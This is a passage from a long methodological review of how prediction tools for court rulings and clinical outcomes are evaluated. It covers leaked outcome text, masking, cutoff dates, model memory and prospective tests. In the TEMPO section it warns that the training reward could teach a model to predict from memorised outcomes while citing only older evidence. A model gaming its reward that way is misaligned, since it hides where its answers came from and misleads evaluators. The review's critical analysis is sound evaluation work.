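Researchers can check whether masking works when they also have a text written before the outcome. For each of 15,000 chest X-ray examinations, Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, had a short note written beforehand on why the patient needed the examination and a radiologist's report written afterwards. The models had to predict whether the report recorded any of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

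| Text given to the model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.979 | 0.836 |
| Report without the names of the five findings | 0.974 | 0.784 |
| Report also without synonyms and descriptive phrases | 0.973 | 0.749 |
| Note written before the examination | 0.749 | 0.223 |

Masking the giveaway words in the reports lowered the AUROC by 0.006, so a researcher who had only the reports might have concluded that the model hardly needed those words. With the earlier note instead of the report, the AUROC was more than 0.2 lower. This case is extreme because software had extracted the labels from the same reports, so a masked report still holds most of what determined the label. A tribunal summary is less closely tied to its label, but a small drop after masking is still weak evidence that little has leaked. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that deleting the names of illnesses from patient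 summaries left the gap unchanged.

The effect of masking also depends on the model. Ovcharov masked the names of the answers in the six tasks where the search program had done well, and confirmed that the program then did no better than always giving the most common answer. On the Dutch task, the accuracy of the language model Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within one point of its original accuracy on five of the six tasks. According to Ovcharov, models that still got the Dutch task right were using the name of the Procurator General's office, which the masking had left elsewhere in the document.

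Masking also changed which model scored highest. Claude Sonnet 5 led on both the French decision-type task and the Lithuanian court-type task once the names were masked. Two other models had led on the unmasked versions, and each lost 10 to 12 points with masking. Ovcharov recommends publishing masked scores for several models of different strength. The masking experiments on employment claims used only the phrase model, and a stronger model might recover more of the outcome from the same masked text.

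### Paragraph numbers in Strasbourg judgments

A cue can be something no lawyer would think to mark, such as a paragraph number. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a widely used set of about 11,000 cases in which a model reads the facts section and predicts whether the court found a violation. Their model's macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.51 when they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases.

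The paragraph numbers gave the outcome away because of how the court lays out its documents. Nearly three-quarters of the "no violation" cases used for training were applications that the court had declared inadmissible, often for procedural reasons. In the other judgments, a section on procedure comes before the facts, so the facts start at about paragraph 6 on average, compared with about paragraph 2 in the "no violation" group. Inadmissible cases also open the facts with a stock sentence on the applicant's nationality and lawyer, so the word "represented" appears in 68% of the "no violation" cases and 17% of the others. Inserting that word into the facts of a case with a violation flipped a trained model's prediction.

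When Santosh and colleagues retrained the model without paragraph numbers, it scored 0.83, slightly higher than before. The model had relied heavily on the numbers but did not need them, because other clues to the same distinction remained. For example, the facts in "no violation" cases averaged 35 sentences, compared with 55 in violation cases.

To find more of these clues, the researchers trained very small decision trees, which predict the outcome from a handful of words. They noted those words, removed them and repeated the process with new trees. An expert on the court then marked the words with no legal bearing on the outcome, including "represented", "national" and "lawyer". Reviewing these words takes an expert much less time than reading thousands of cases.

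The researchers left these words in the text and added components that predict, from the main model's internal representation of a case, whether the words appear, how long the text is and which country the applicant is suing. They trained the main model to make those predictions fail, which pushed it to discard the information. With all three kinds of clue suppressed, the model still scored 0.82.

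That score could mean that genuine legal signal survives, but Santosh and colleagues also checked which paragraphs the model relied on. The same expert had marked the paragraphs that pointed to a violation in 25 test cases. Picking paragraphs at random would match the expert's choices 28% of the time. The original model matched 30% and the cleaned model 34%. The expert knew many of these decisions, so hindsight may have influenced the marking. But the cleaned model relied mostly on paragraphs the expert had not chosen, and the researchers suspect that it was using other irrelevant clues instead.

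A harder version of the task used only admissible cases and told the model which rights the applicant had invoked. On the strictest measure, which tests whether a model can tell successful complaints from unsuccessful ones, scores were about 0.6 with or without the suppression. Much of the 0.82 score therefore probably comes from recognising inadmissible cases. That score is also well above the scores in the matched comparison on Strasbourg cases, where no model scored more than 0.67 on the early documents, although the two studies used different sets of cases.

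### Masking too much

A mask can also remove information that the user would have. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) tested models that predict which laws apply to a case. The case descriptions sometimes gave the section numbers of those laws, so the researchers replaced every number with a fixed character. This also removed dates and sums of money, which they considered unimportant for choosing a law. Removing these could seriously harm predictions of who wins, since a claim may fail because it was a week late.

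*A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* describes models that classify children's respiratory illnesses from Indian hospital records. The researchers first replaced diagnostic words such as "wheeze" and "bronchitis" with a placeholder, and set the model to ignore it so that it could not become a cue itself. They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input pushed a prediction up or down, and found that the notes on the chest examination had a large influence. These notes contained phrases such as "wheeze present", so the researchers dropped the whole field.

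Masking the chest findings was a sensible precaution if doctors recorded them after reaching a diagnosis. But a doctor normally listens to a child's chest before deciding what is wrong, and a tool meant for that moment should have the result. The researchers can't decide from the words alone whether to mask them, and would need to know when the doctor wrote them.

### What masking did to discharge forecasts

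Masking can change a model's probabilities much more than its ranking of patients. Cho, Bow and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to predict which spine-surgery patients would go home the day after the operation. The task and the total number of patients (1,956) are the same as in the earlier spine-surgery study. They trained a language model on the notes and used SHAP to find the most influential words. They then masked those that were also on a list of discharge terms and retrained the model.

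With notes as the only input, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), improved from 0.09 to 0.07. The model found 57% of the next-day discharges instead of 68%, and its positive predictions were right 66% of the time instead of 61%. A hospital might accept this modest loss in return for more cautious forecasts. But a separate model that used only structured data, such as details recorded around the operation, had an AUROC of 0.95, so the hospital may not need the notes.

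When given masked notes combined with the structured data, three of the four models predicted that nobody would go home the next day, and the fourth identified only 9% of those who did. Their AUROCs were still between 0.89 and 0.93, so they ranked patients well, but almost none of the probabilities exceeded 50%, the usual cut-off for a positive prediction. Cho and colleagues recommend choosing a different cut-off or sorting patients into risk bands.

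The Brier scores of these masked models, 0.02 to 0.03, aren't comparable with the higher (worse) scores of 0.09 to 0.19 from the models before this masking. The published figures imply that about 22% of patients went home the next day in the first test, but only about 4% in the second. Cho and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The Brier score depends heavily on that share. A program that gave every patient the average probability would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17 in the first test and 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.04 in the second. LightGBM, the best of the four models before masking, scored 0.09 and 0.02, about half as much each time. By that comparison, masking did not noticeably improve its probabilities.

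## Testing a model on what was known at the time

A researcher can give the model only documents that existed when the prediction was needed, instead of masking parts of a description written after the decision. This removes the judge's choice of facts as well as the judge's wording. A large language model may still remember the case from its training or find the result on the web.

### Choosing the moment of prediction

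The rule that sets the decision time has to work without knowledge of the outcome. "Twenty-four hours after admission" and "the day the claim form reaches the tribunal" both qualify. "Twelve hours before death" does not, because the researcher has to pick some other point for patients who survive, such as 12 hours before discharge, and the model can learn to tell the two points apart.

Choosing the prediction time based on the outcome also produces a worse model. Using a public intensive-care dataset, researchers trained some models with a prediction time that depended on the outcome and others with one that didn't, then tested both on data arranged as a hospital would see them. For deaths in hospital, the AUROC was 0.831 with the outcome-dependent time and 0.882 with the independent one. For low potassium in the blood, the figures were 0.740 and 0.829.

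If a prediction system is already in use, an evaluation on old records can request predictions by the same rule. According to *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*, hospital software requests a prediction either on a schedule, such as every 24 hours, or when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a laboratory result. An evaluation that follows a schedule is easier to interpret, because doctors order more laboratory tests for patients who worry them, and counting one prediction per result gives those patients more weight.

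In court cases, a stage of the procedure can serve as the cutoff for what a model may use. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on US Supreme Court cases and set the cutoff at the end of oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question both sides. The model could use the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the argument. Stiglitz left out the date of the ruling, which some earlier models had used. That date isn't known at the time of the argument, and it can hint at the result because a divided court may take longer to decide.

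### Sorting the inputs

For each item, the researcher then needs to know who wrote it, when they last changed it and when the intended user could first read it. The researcher keeps the item only if the user could read it before the decision. For a hospital test, the relevant time is when the result reached the record. This stricter rule slightly lowered a model's score on the EarlyDx benchmark.

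The table does this for the invented dismissal claim, with two users. The supervisor decides on 10 May whether to spend money on the claim, and the firm decides on 15 January whether to settle.

| Input | Who wrote it, and when | Supervisor, 10 May | Firm, 15 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's account of the dismissal | Supervisor, 8 May | Usable | Usable |
| Time sheets | Supervisor, before March; the firm holds them | Only if the supervisor kept copies | Usable |
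| Firm's response | Firm's lawyer, June | No | Usable |
| Manager's witness statement, first version | Manager, 20 November | No | Usable |
| Manager's witness statement, corrected version | Manager, 28 January | No | No |
| Success rate of similar claims | Researcher, from published rulings | Rulings up to 10 May only | Rulings up to 15 January only |
| Admission that nobody interviewed the colleague | Manager, at the February hearing | No | No |
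| Account of the facts in the judgment | Judge, the following March | No | No |
| Days between hearing and judgment | Tribunal's records, the following March | No | No |

The time sheets existed in May, but using them in a model would address the firm's question, not the supervisor's. The witness statement is harder to handle because the case file after the hearing probably contains only the corrected version. To test a forecast for the firm, the researcher needs the November text, either by saving a dated copy that month or by finding one that somebody else saved. If only the final version survives and nobody knows when it changed, leaving it out is the safe choice.

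In hospitals, the steps that extract and prepare data for a live prediction should match the steps used to build the model. A researcher can check this with little effort by saving the inputs that the live system assembles today and rebuilding them from the archive a month later. Any difference is an item that arrived late or that somebody edited.

### What a language model remembers

The usual remedy for a model's memory of a case is an instruction to use only information from before a certain date.

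*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how well that works by examining the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Software splits the reasons into single claims. It counts any claim that states the outcome or its consequences as leaked, and exempts general background, such as the court having nine justices. For any other claim, the software searches for the earliest date on which someone could have verified it and compares that date with the cut-off.

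The researchers then estimate how much each claim matters. They have a model predict from random selections of the claims and average the change when a given claim joins a selection. This average is the claim's Shapley value, *φ*. The leakage score is the leaked share of the total weight:

leakage = (sum of |*φ*| over leaked claims) / (sum of |*φ*| over all claims).

Suppose three claims shift a forecast by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and only the first comes from after the cut-off. One claim in three has leaked, but the score is 0.30/0.50 = 60% because it weights each claim by how much it shifts the forecast.

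Zhang and colleagues applied this to 98 Supreme Court cases, 152 basketball contracts and 100 rankings of company shares, using Claude Sonnet 4 throughout. They also tested their own remedy, TimeSPEC, which searches for evidence dated before the cut-off, discards every claim that fails the date check and predicts from the rest. In the table, lower Brier scores and pay errors are better, as are higher rank correlations.

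| Method | Court: leakage | Court: Brier score | Pay: leakage | Pay: error | Shares: leakage | Shares: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about dates | 0.3% | 0.205 | 24.0% | 26% | 17.1% | 0.54 |
| Told to ignore later information | 0.1% | 0.201 | 16.9% | 34% | 3.4% | 0.52 |
| TimeSPEC | 0.8% | 0.228 | 6.0% | 38% | 0.1% | 0.17 |

TimeSPEC lowered accuracy slightly on court cases and a great deal on shares. Most of the accuracy lost on shares probably came from information that was not available at the time. The task was to rank companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, and nobody in December 2019 could have used the pandemic to do it. In one ranking, the model was told to use only information from before 1 December and put all five companies in the right order, but five of its 37 claims came from results that one of the companies published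 on 4 December.

The court cases had almost no leaked claims. One of these cases was *Dobbs*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. With a cut-off three weeks before the ruling, the three methods gave Mississippi, which won, a 65–85% chance of winning. When given no instruction about dates, the model supported its forecast with 13 claims, the latest from 2020. Zhang and colleagues conclude that legal prediction is less prone to this kind of leak because it relies on old precedents.

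The conclusion doesn't follow from the claims alone. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, so its training data must have covered *Dobbs*. A model can reproduce an outcome from its training data while citing only old precedents, and the measure would not detect this. To check that the stated reasons mattered, the researchers removed the prediction from the text and had the same model predict again from the rest. The probability was almost the same, but the model could have drawn on the same training data both times.

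The poor scores are better evidence that the model wasn't simply recalling the rulings. According to the newsletter Legalytics, the side that brings a case to the Supreme Court has historically won at least 66% of the time. Always giving that side a 66% chance would score 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22, about the same as all three methods scored. A model that confidently remembered most of the results would score close to 0.

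### Training a model to respect a date

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tries to change the model instead of filtering what it writes. During training, the model answers each question several times and lists its evidence with dates. If any answer contains a claim from after the cut-off, each answer's reward depends only on how few such claims it has. If none does, the reward depends mainly on the accuracy of the prediction.

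They trained two open Qwen models and tested them on 100 cases from the Supreme Court and federal appeals courts. As a control, they ran the same models without this training on 90 cases decided after February 2026, too late for either model to have learned the results. The Brier scores below are converted from the published scores.

| Method | Qwen3: leaked claims | Qwen3: Brier score | Qwen3.5: leaked claims | Qwen3.5: Brier score |
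|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore later information | 2.2% | 0.243 | 2.1% | 0.325 |
| Also given date-filtered search results | 3.2% | 0.125 | 4.0% | 0.110 |
| TimeSPEC | 0.1% | 0.176 | 0.8% | 0.189 |
| TEMPO | 0.7% | 0.196 | 0.6% | 0.259 |
| Told to ignore later information, new cases | 0.0% | 0.293 | 0.0% | 0.353 |

On this evidence, TEMPO reduces leakage and improves accuracy for both law and athletes' pay. The score fell only on shares with the newer model, from 0.690 to 0.630 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method takes about six hours of training for each combination of model and task, and it requires access to the model's weights.

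On the new cases, both untrained models did worse than a program that always answers 50%, which scores 0.25. Zhang and Stadie treat the trained models' lead over these untrained models as proof of genuine prediction, but they tested the trained models on old cases and the untrained models on new ones. The trained models' scores on the new cases would settle whether the lead reflects genuine prediction. TEMPO rewards correct predictions on old cases as long as the cited evidence appears free of later information, which could teach a model to predict from memory and cite older evidence.

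The very good scores with search results are also suspicious. Zhang and Stadie set each cut-off at the day the result became public and accept information from that day, so a news report of the ruling published that afternoon would pass both the search filter and the leak count. Setting the cut-off at least a day earlier would remove this doubt.

### Date filters in web search

Even a correct cut-off date doesn't keep out later information if the search filter lets later pages through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. For each question, they collected about 100 pages from Google, with the search limited to dates before the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model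 that had been given the answer graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (revealed the answer).

| Finding | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave it away | 41% | 55% |

The model gave the same grade as people on 76% of the 134 pages that both had graded, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

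Later information got in several ways. Some pages had an early publication date but their owners kept updating them, such as a database of missile launches from 2017. Others were old articles with a newer list of related stories beside them. A 2016 article about North Korea carried a snippet about a launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer to the question. Some pages had a false date, such as one "last updated" in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

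A search for leaked sentences would miss the fourth route. A forecaster asked whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024 could find a timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025 that contained no war. The entries from before the cut-off were fair inputs, but the absence of a war in the later entries revealed the answer.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The questions postdated the training of the forecasting model, gpt-oss-120b. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that strongly hinted at or gave away the answer.

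The researchers measured the size of this effect only on questions they chose because the answer had leaked. In an ordinary search, the model would also have received dozens of clean pages along with the leaky ones, a mixture they didn't test. On their own, about 70 clean pages per question barely improved the model's forecasts, which were hardly better than a constant 50%.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved before the outcome, although they did not test one. They note a weakness in an existing system that stores old pages but uses today's Google ranking to choose among them. Google may now rank a page highly because of what happened later. Leakage was also lower for more recent questions. Later information appeared in 46% of the pages Google returned for questions opened in 2021, compared with 27% for 2025.

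### Forecasts recorded before the ruling

A *prospective test* avoids all these problems because the researcher records the predictions before the courts rule, when there is no ruling to remember or look up.

JURI SAYS, the public website that Medvedeva built for the European Court of Human Rights, comes close to this. Every month the system trains a new model on all the data except the latest month's, then predicts that month's decisions from the communicated cases (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *JURI SAYS*). It therefore avoids the gap between scores on early documents and scores on judgments, and its model has not been trained on later rulings. The same paper reported an accuracy of 75%, and a year later Medvedeva and colleagues put it at around 70%.

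However, COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, an assessment by a research project on law and computing, found in October 2021 that the site showed predictions only after the judgments were out, although the method would allow predictions for pending cases. The assessment also noted that accuracy varied a lot from month to month. Visitors to the site could see how well the method did on documents written before the judgment, but had to trust the researchers that nobody had adjusted the method after seeing the results.

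Researchers usually run real prospective tests on US Supreme Court cases. Stiglitz describes a contest, with results published in 2004, in which Theodore Ruger and others compared an algorithm's forecasts for a coming term with those of 83 legal experts. The algorithm used six facts about each case, such as the subject and the type of parties, and got 75% of cases right. The experts, forecasting before oral argument, got 59% right, or 66% when the experts on each case voted.

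Stiglitz's model correctly predicted the outcome of 82% of cases in the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76% for the combined forecasts of players on a prediction website. The model was tested after the rulings, although Stiglitz now also uses it for live forecasts. Recent terms have had 50 to 60 cases, so the model's lead amounts to about three cases, and Stiglitz advises caution for that reason. The players were better at predicting individual justices' votes, with 80% correct compared with the model's 74%.

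*Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports a small prospective test of three legal AI tools on *Chatrie v. United States*. The case concerned a bank robber whom the police had found with a geofence warrant, an order to Google for data on the phones near the scene. Lawyers gave each tool the same briefs, record and argument transcript. They published the forecasts on 17 June, before the ruling, so the tools could not have drawn on it. All three tools predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2.

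On 29 June, the court ruled 6–3 that privacy protections cover phone location data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The tools correctly predicted who would win, but each was wrong about at least one justice. They also predicted that the court would object to how little judges had supervised the police search, but the court left it to the lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

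Even the result depends on how outcomes are defined. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) describes the decision as a reversal, while the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment* reports that the justices vacated the earlier ruling. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether reversing and vacating count as the same outcome. Three correct answers about one case prove very little, since a tool that always predicted a reversal would usually be right. The lawyers who ran the test don't claim it shows accuracy.

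Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models were released before the term opened, so its rulings could not have been in their training data. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from patterns in which justices usually vote together. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court then decided on narrow technical grounds.

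### Few cases and slow outcomes

A Supreme Court term has too few cases to separate good forecasters from ordinary ones. Suppose a tool has a true accuracy of 70%, and always predicting a win for the side that brought the case is right 66% of the time. A test would need about 1,100 cases, or roughly 20 terms, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the tool's true accuracy were 80%, the test would need about 80 cases, which is still more than one term.

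The more forecasters take part, the more luck raises the best score. The founder of FantasySCOTUS, a contest for predicting Supreme Court rulings, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. If 100 players each had a 70% chance of predicting each of 55 cases correctly, independently of one another, the best score would also average about 85%. Luck can likewise inflate the score when a company tests 20 versions of a model on one term and advertises the winner.

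While researchers wait for more cases, the court, the law and the models all change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated tasks, including legal citations. A model's score on the latest year's tasks predicted its score in the following year with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did. A test that runs for ten terms would therefore be a poor guide to the current year, and the model's makers would probably have withdrawn it before the test ended.

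Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying courts with more cases. The European Court of Human Rights decided 762 cases by judgment in 2020. A communicated case can wait years for a ruling, but a researcher could publish forecasts today for every one still pending, and the court might rule on hundreds of them within a year. The court takes cases in order of importance and urgency, so the first results would not be typical of the rest.

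## Judging a system that advises decision-makers

A company might offer the supervisor's lawyer a tool that is "80% accurate" on employment claims. Forecasts recorded before the rulings would show whether that figure holds for open claims, but the lawyer also needs to know whether the tool would improve their advice. A regulator deciding whether to approve a medical tool and a reviewer of a paper about one face the same difficulty. People can cite a single accuracy figure to support four different claims.

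### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recovers past outcomes | Its answers match the results of finished cases | Whether it works without text from after the decision |
| It forecasts | Its answers from decision-time input match the later results | Whether the lawyer already does as well |
| It forecasts better than its user | Lawyer and tool forecast the same cases from the same input | Whether the lawyer would follow the right forecasts and ignore the wrong ones |
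| Its users decide better with it | A trial that gives the tool to some lawyers at random | Whether other users, or a newer version, would give the same result |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, similarly distinguish predictive accuracy from effect on decisions for software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They note that a tool may predict more accurately than judges without improving their decisions, and that even a very accurate tool has little effect if judges disregard it.

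A tool can also help someone who is more accurate than it is. Suppose the lawyer gets 70 claims in 100 right and the tool gets 65 right, including 20 of the 30 the lawyer gets wrong. A lawyer who always knew when to defer to the tool would get 90 right, while one who always deferred would get 65. The two accuracy figures don't show how many claims a real lawyer would get right when using the tool.

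### Unequal comparisons between people and models

Leaked text usually helps a model more than it helps a person. A model trained on thousands of judgments learns which phrases go with losing, while a lawyer reads the facts for their legal merit and may not notice the phrasing. This may partly explain why a model with only 200 suspect phrases beat the legal experts on employment claims. In the earlier arithmetic, the model was right 65% of the time at decision time and 80% on post-hoc text. If a lawyer gets 70% right from the claim form and 73% from the judge's summary, the model is seven points ahead when tested on judgments but five points behind in May, when the supervisor needs advice.

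Giving people and software the same clean text doesn't make the test realistic either. A doctor in an emergency department can see that a patient is pale and sweating, but a typed record may leave that out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the opposite problem in laboratory studies of reoffending, where people see a short list of relevant facts instead of the mass of reports and impressions a judge has to sort through. In one well-known experiment, people without legal training did about as well as the software, but they learned after each answer whether they were right. Studies without that feedback found that people were considerably less accurate.

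*Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with radiologists on 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease. The models named the disease after reading findings that the same radiologists had written, perhaps with a diagnosis already in mind. The radiologists' scores came from their original reports, and nobody retested them on the models' input.

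For breast disease, the radiologists correctly judged whether the disease was cancer in 92% of cases, and the models in 75–81%. The models named the right disease more often, in 64–68% of cases against 60% for the radiologists, but the researchers marked a report as wrong if it gave a risk category without a disease name, and the radiologists did not know they would be graded on the name.

### Past decisions as the standard

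A forecast of a ruling is correct if the court rules that way, even if the court made a mistake. That is the right standard for the supervisor, whose money depends on the actual ruling, but a poor one for a tool that advises the judge, because the tool would be scored as correct for repeating the judge's errors.

Medical tools are often judged against clinicians' own decisions because nobody has a better standard. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (2026) describes a model trained on 707,598 visits to imitate clinicians' diagnoses and orders. Its AUROC, pooled over all diagnoses, was 0.995, but its macro-F1 was only 0.384, so it was much weaker on rare diagnoses than the pooled figure suggests. If a doctor missed an illness, the model was marked correct for missing it too. The researchers used clinicians' decisions as labels because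 reliable labels were infeasible to obtain, and they then ran a blinded comparison between the model's recommendations and the clinicians' decisions.

Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, tested whether models would choose the same treatment as a team of heart specialists in Berlin. The team had chosen surgery for 24 of 80 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve, and a replacement valve delivered by catheter for the other 56. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models scored between −0.47 and 0.22 when they received the original medical reports. The best score rose to 0.63 when they received short summaries and an outline of the treatment guidelines.

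Physicians had written those summaries by hand, using the list of characteristics in the team's meeting record. They had already done much of the work of deciding what mattered, so a hospital that fed the model its ordinary reports would not get 0.63. The models are also old by now; the newest are GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Even perfect agreement with the team's decisions would not show that the patients did well.

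Some decisions aren't predictions. A judge may send someone to prison for punishment or deterrence without expecting them to commit another crime. Researchers who treat the sentence as the judge's forecast will find errors that the judge never made. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it lends the money. This is an example of the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If the warehouse firm settles with the supervisor in January, there is no ruling, so a model trained on rulings learns only from claims that did not settle. Zhang and colleagues included only patients who had surgery, because examining the removed tissue gave a certain diagnosis. Their study therefore leaves out growths that doctors considered harmless and did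 not remove.

Researchers can guess the missing outcomes. For a jailed defendant, they might assume the reoffending rate of released defendants with the same age and record. But the judge may have jailed this defendant because of something that isn't in the database, such as a threat made in court, and then the guess is too low.

A study by Kleinberg and others, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, relied on a New York court assigning cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. Its simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime before trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The simulation assumed that the algorithm's choices would replace the judges'.

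In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an algorithm advises a judge who still makes the decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history, at randomly chosen bail hearings. In every case, the judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a promise to return.

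The judge can make two kinds of error, releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved. Nobody can count the second kind. But because chance decides who gets the score, both groups of hearings should contain about the same share of people who would behave if released. Suppose that in 100 hearings without the score the judge releases 70 people, of whom 50 behave and 20 do not. In 100 hearings with the score, the judge releases 75, of whom 53 behave and 22 do not. Three more well-behaved people went free, so the judge must have demanded cash from three fewer of them. The score has prevented three errors and caused two, a net gain of one error per 100 hearings. In general,

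change in errors = (change in released people who misbehave) − (change in released people who behave).

Both terms on the right are observable, although the judge's total number of errors is not. The method assumes that the score affects an arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

The real trial, with 1,891 hearings in the interim data, found no improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The judge's choice matched the tool's recommendation at 70% of hearings without the score and 75% with it. Always following the recommendation would have produced significantly more errors about missed court dates and new violent crime, largely because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved without it. Results from one county may not hold in others, but a court should ask for this kind of evidence before buying such a tool.

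### Doctors and models at the same point in a case

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the fairer comparisons between a model and physicians. For 79 patients from a Boston emergency department, the researchers gave o1 (an OpenAI model from late 2024) and two senior physicians the same record at three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the resulting lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who had written them, and usually could not tell when asked to guess. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

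| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

o1 led the better physician by nine patients at triage and three at admission. The title of the version published in *Science* in April 2026 no longer contains the word "superhuman". That version covers 76 patients and gives triage scores of 67.1% for the model and 50.0–55.3% for the physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

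This supports the claim that a model can diagnose better than a physician who has the same text. But unlike a doctor on duty, the physicians did not see the patients. The researchers also note that emergency decisions are often less about naming the illness than about who needs a bed and what to do immediately.

Models did much worse on that sort of decision in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which had six models grade a patient's urgency at five points during a conversation with a nurse. The models agreed moderately or substantially with the correct grades on completed records, and less well at every point in the conversations. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored 0.887–0.929 on the same conversations. A hospital that had seen only the results on completed records would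 have had no warning of this. However, the conversations were invented, 425 by a language model and 50 by clinicians, and they may have made the urgency clearer to a clinician than a real patient would.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 21 models information on 29 published cases in stages. Given all the information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary by the hospital group Mass General Brigham. This seems to be the reverse of the Boston result, but the Boston graders only checked whether the right diagnosis was somewhere on the list, which is probably an easier standard. Releasing a published case in stages limits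 how much a model reads at first, but whoever wrote the case still chose every symptom with the diagnosis in mind.

### Trials with people who use the model

A strong model does not automatically help doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

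Beginners may gain more from a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students were randomly assigned to work with or without a model. Those with the model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Specialists can also correct the model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, 6.5% of the model's answers contained clinically significant invented information. Cardiologists usually spotted it, and cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall.

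In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was on file before the visit, so later information could not affect it. Eight weeks afterwards, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%.

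The doctors received AMIE's list before they saw the patients. If a suggestion from AMIE influenced a doctor's diagnosis, it also influenced the answer key used to score AMIE. The comparison between AMIE and the doctors favored the doctors, who had AMIE's transcript as well as their own appointment with the patient. Blinded graders rated the two sets of diagnoses about equally and found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved their care.

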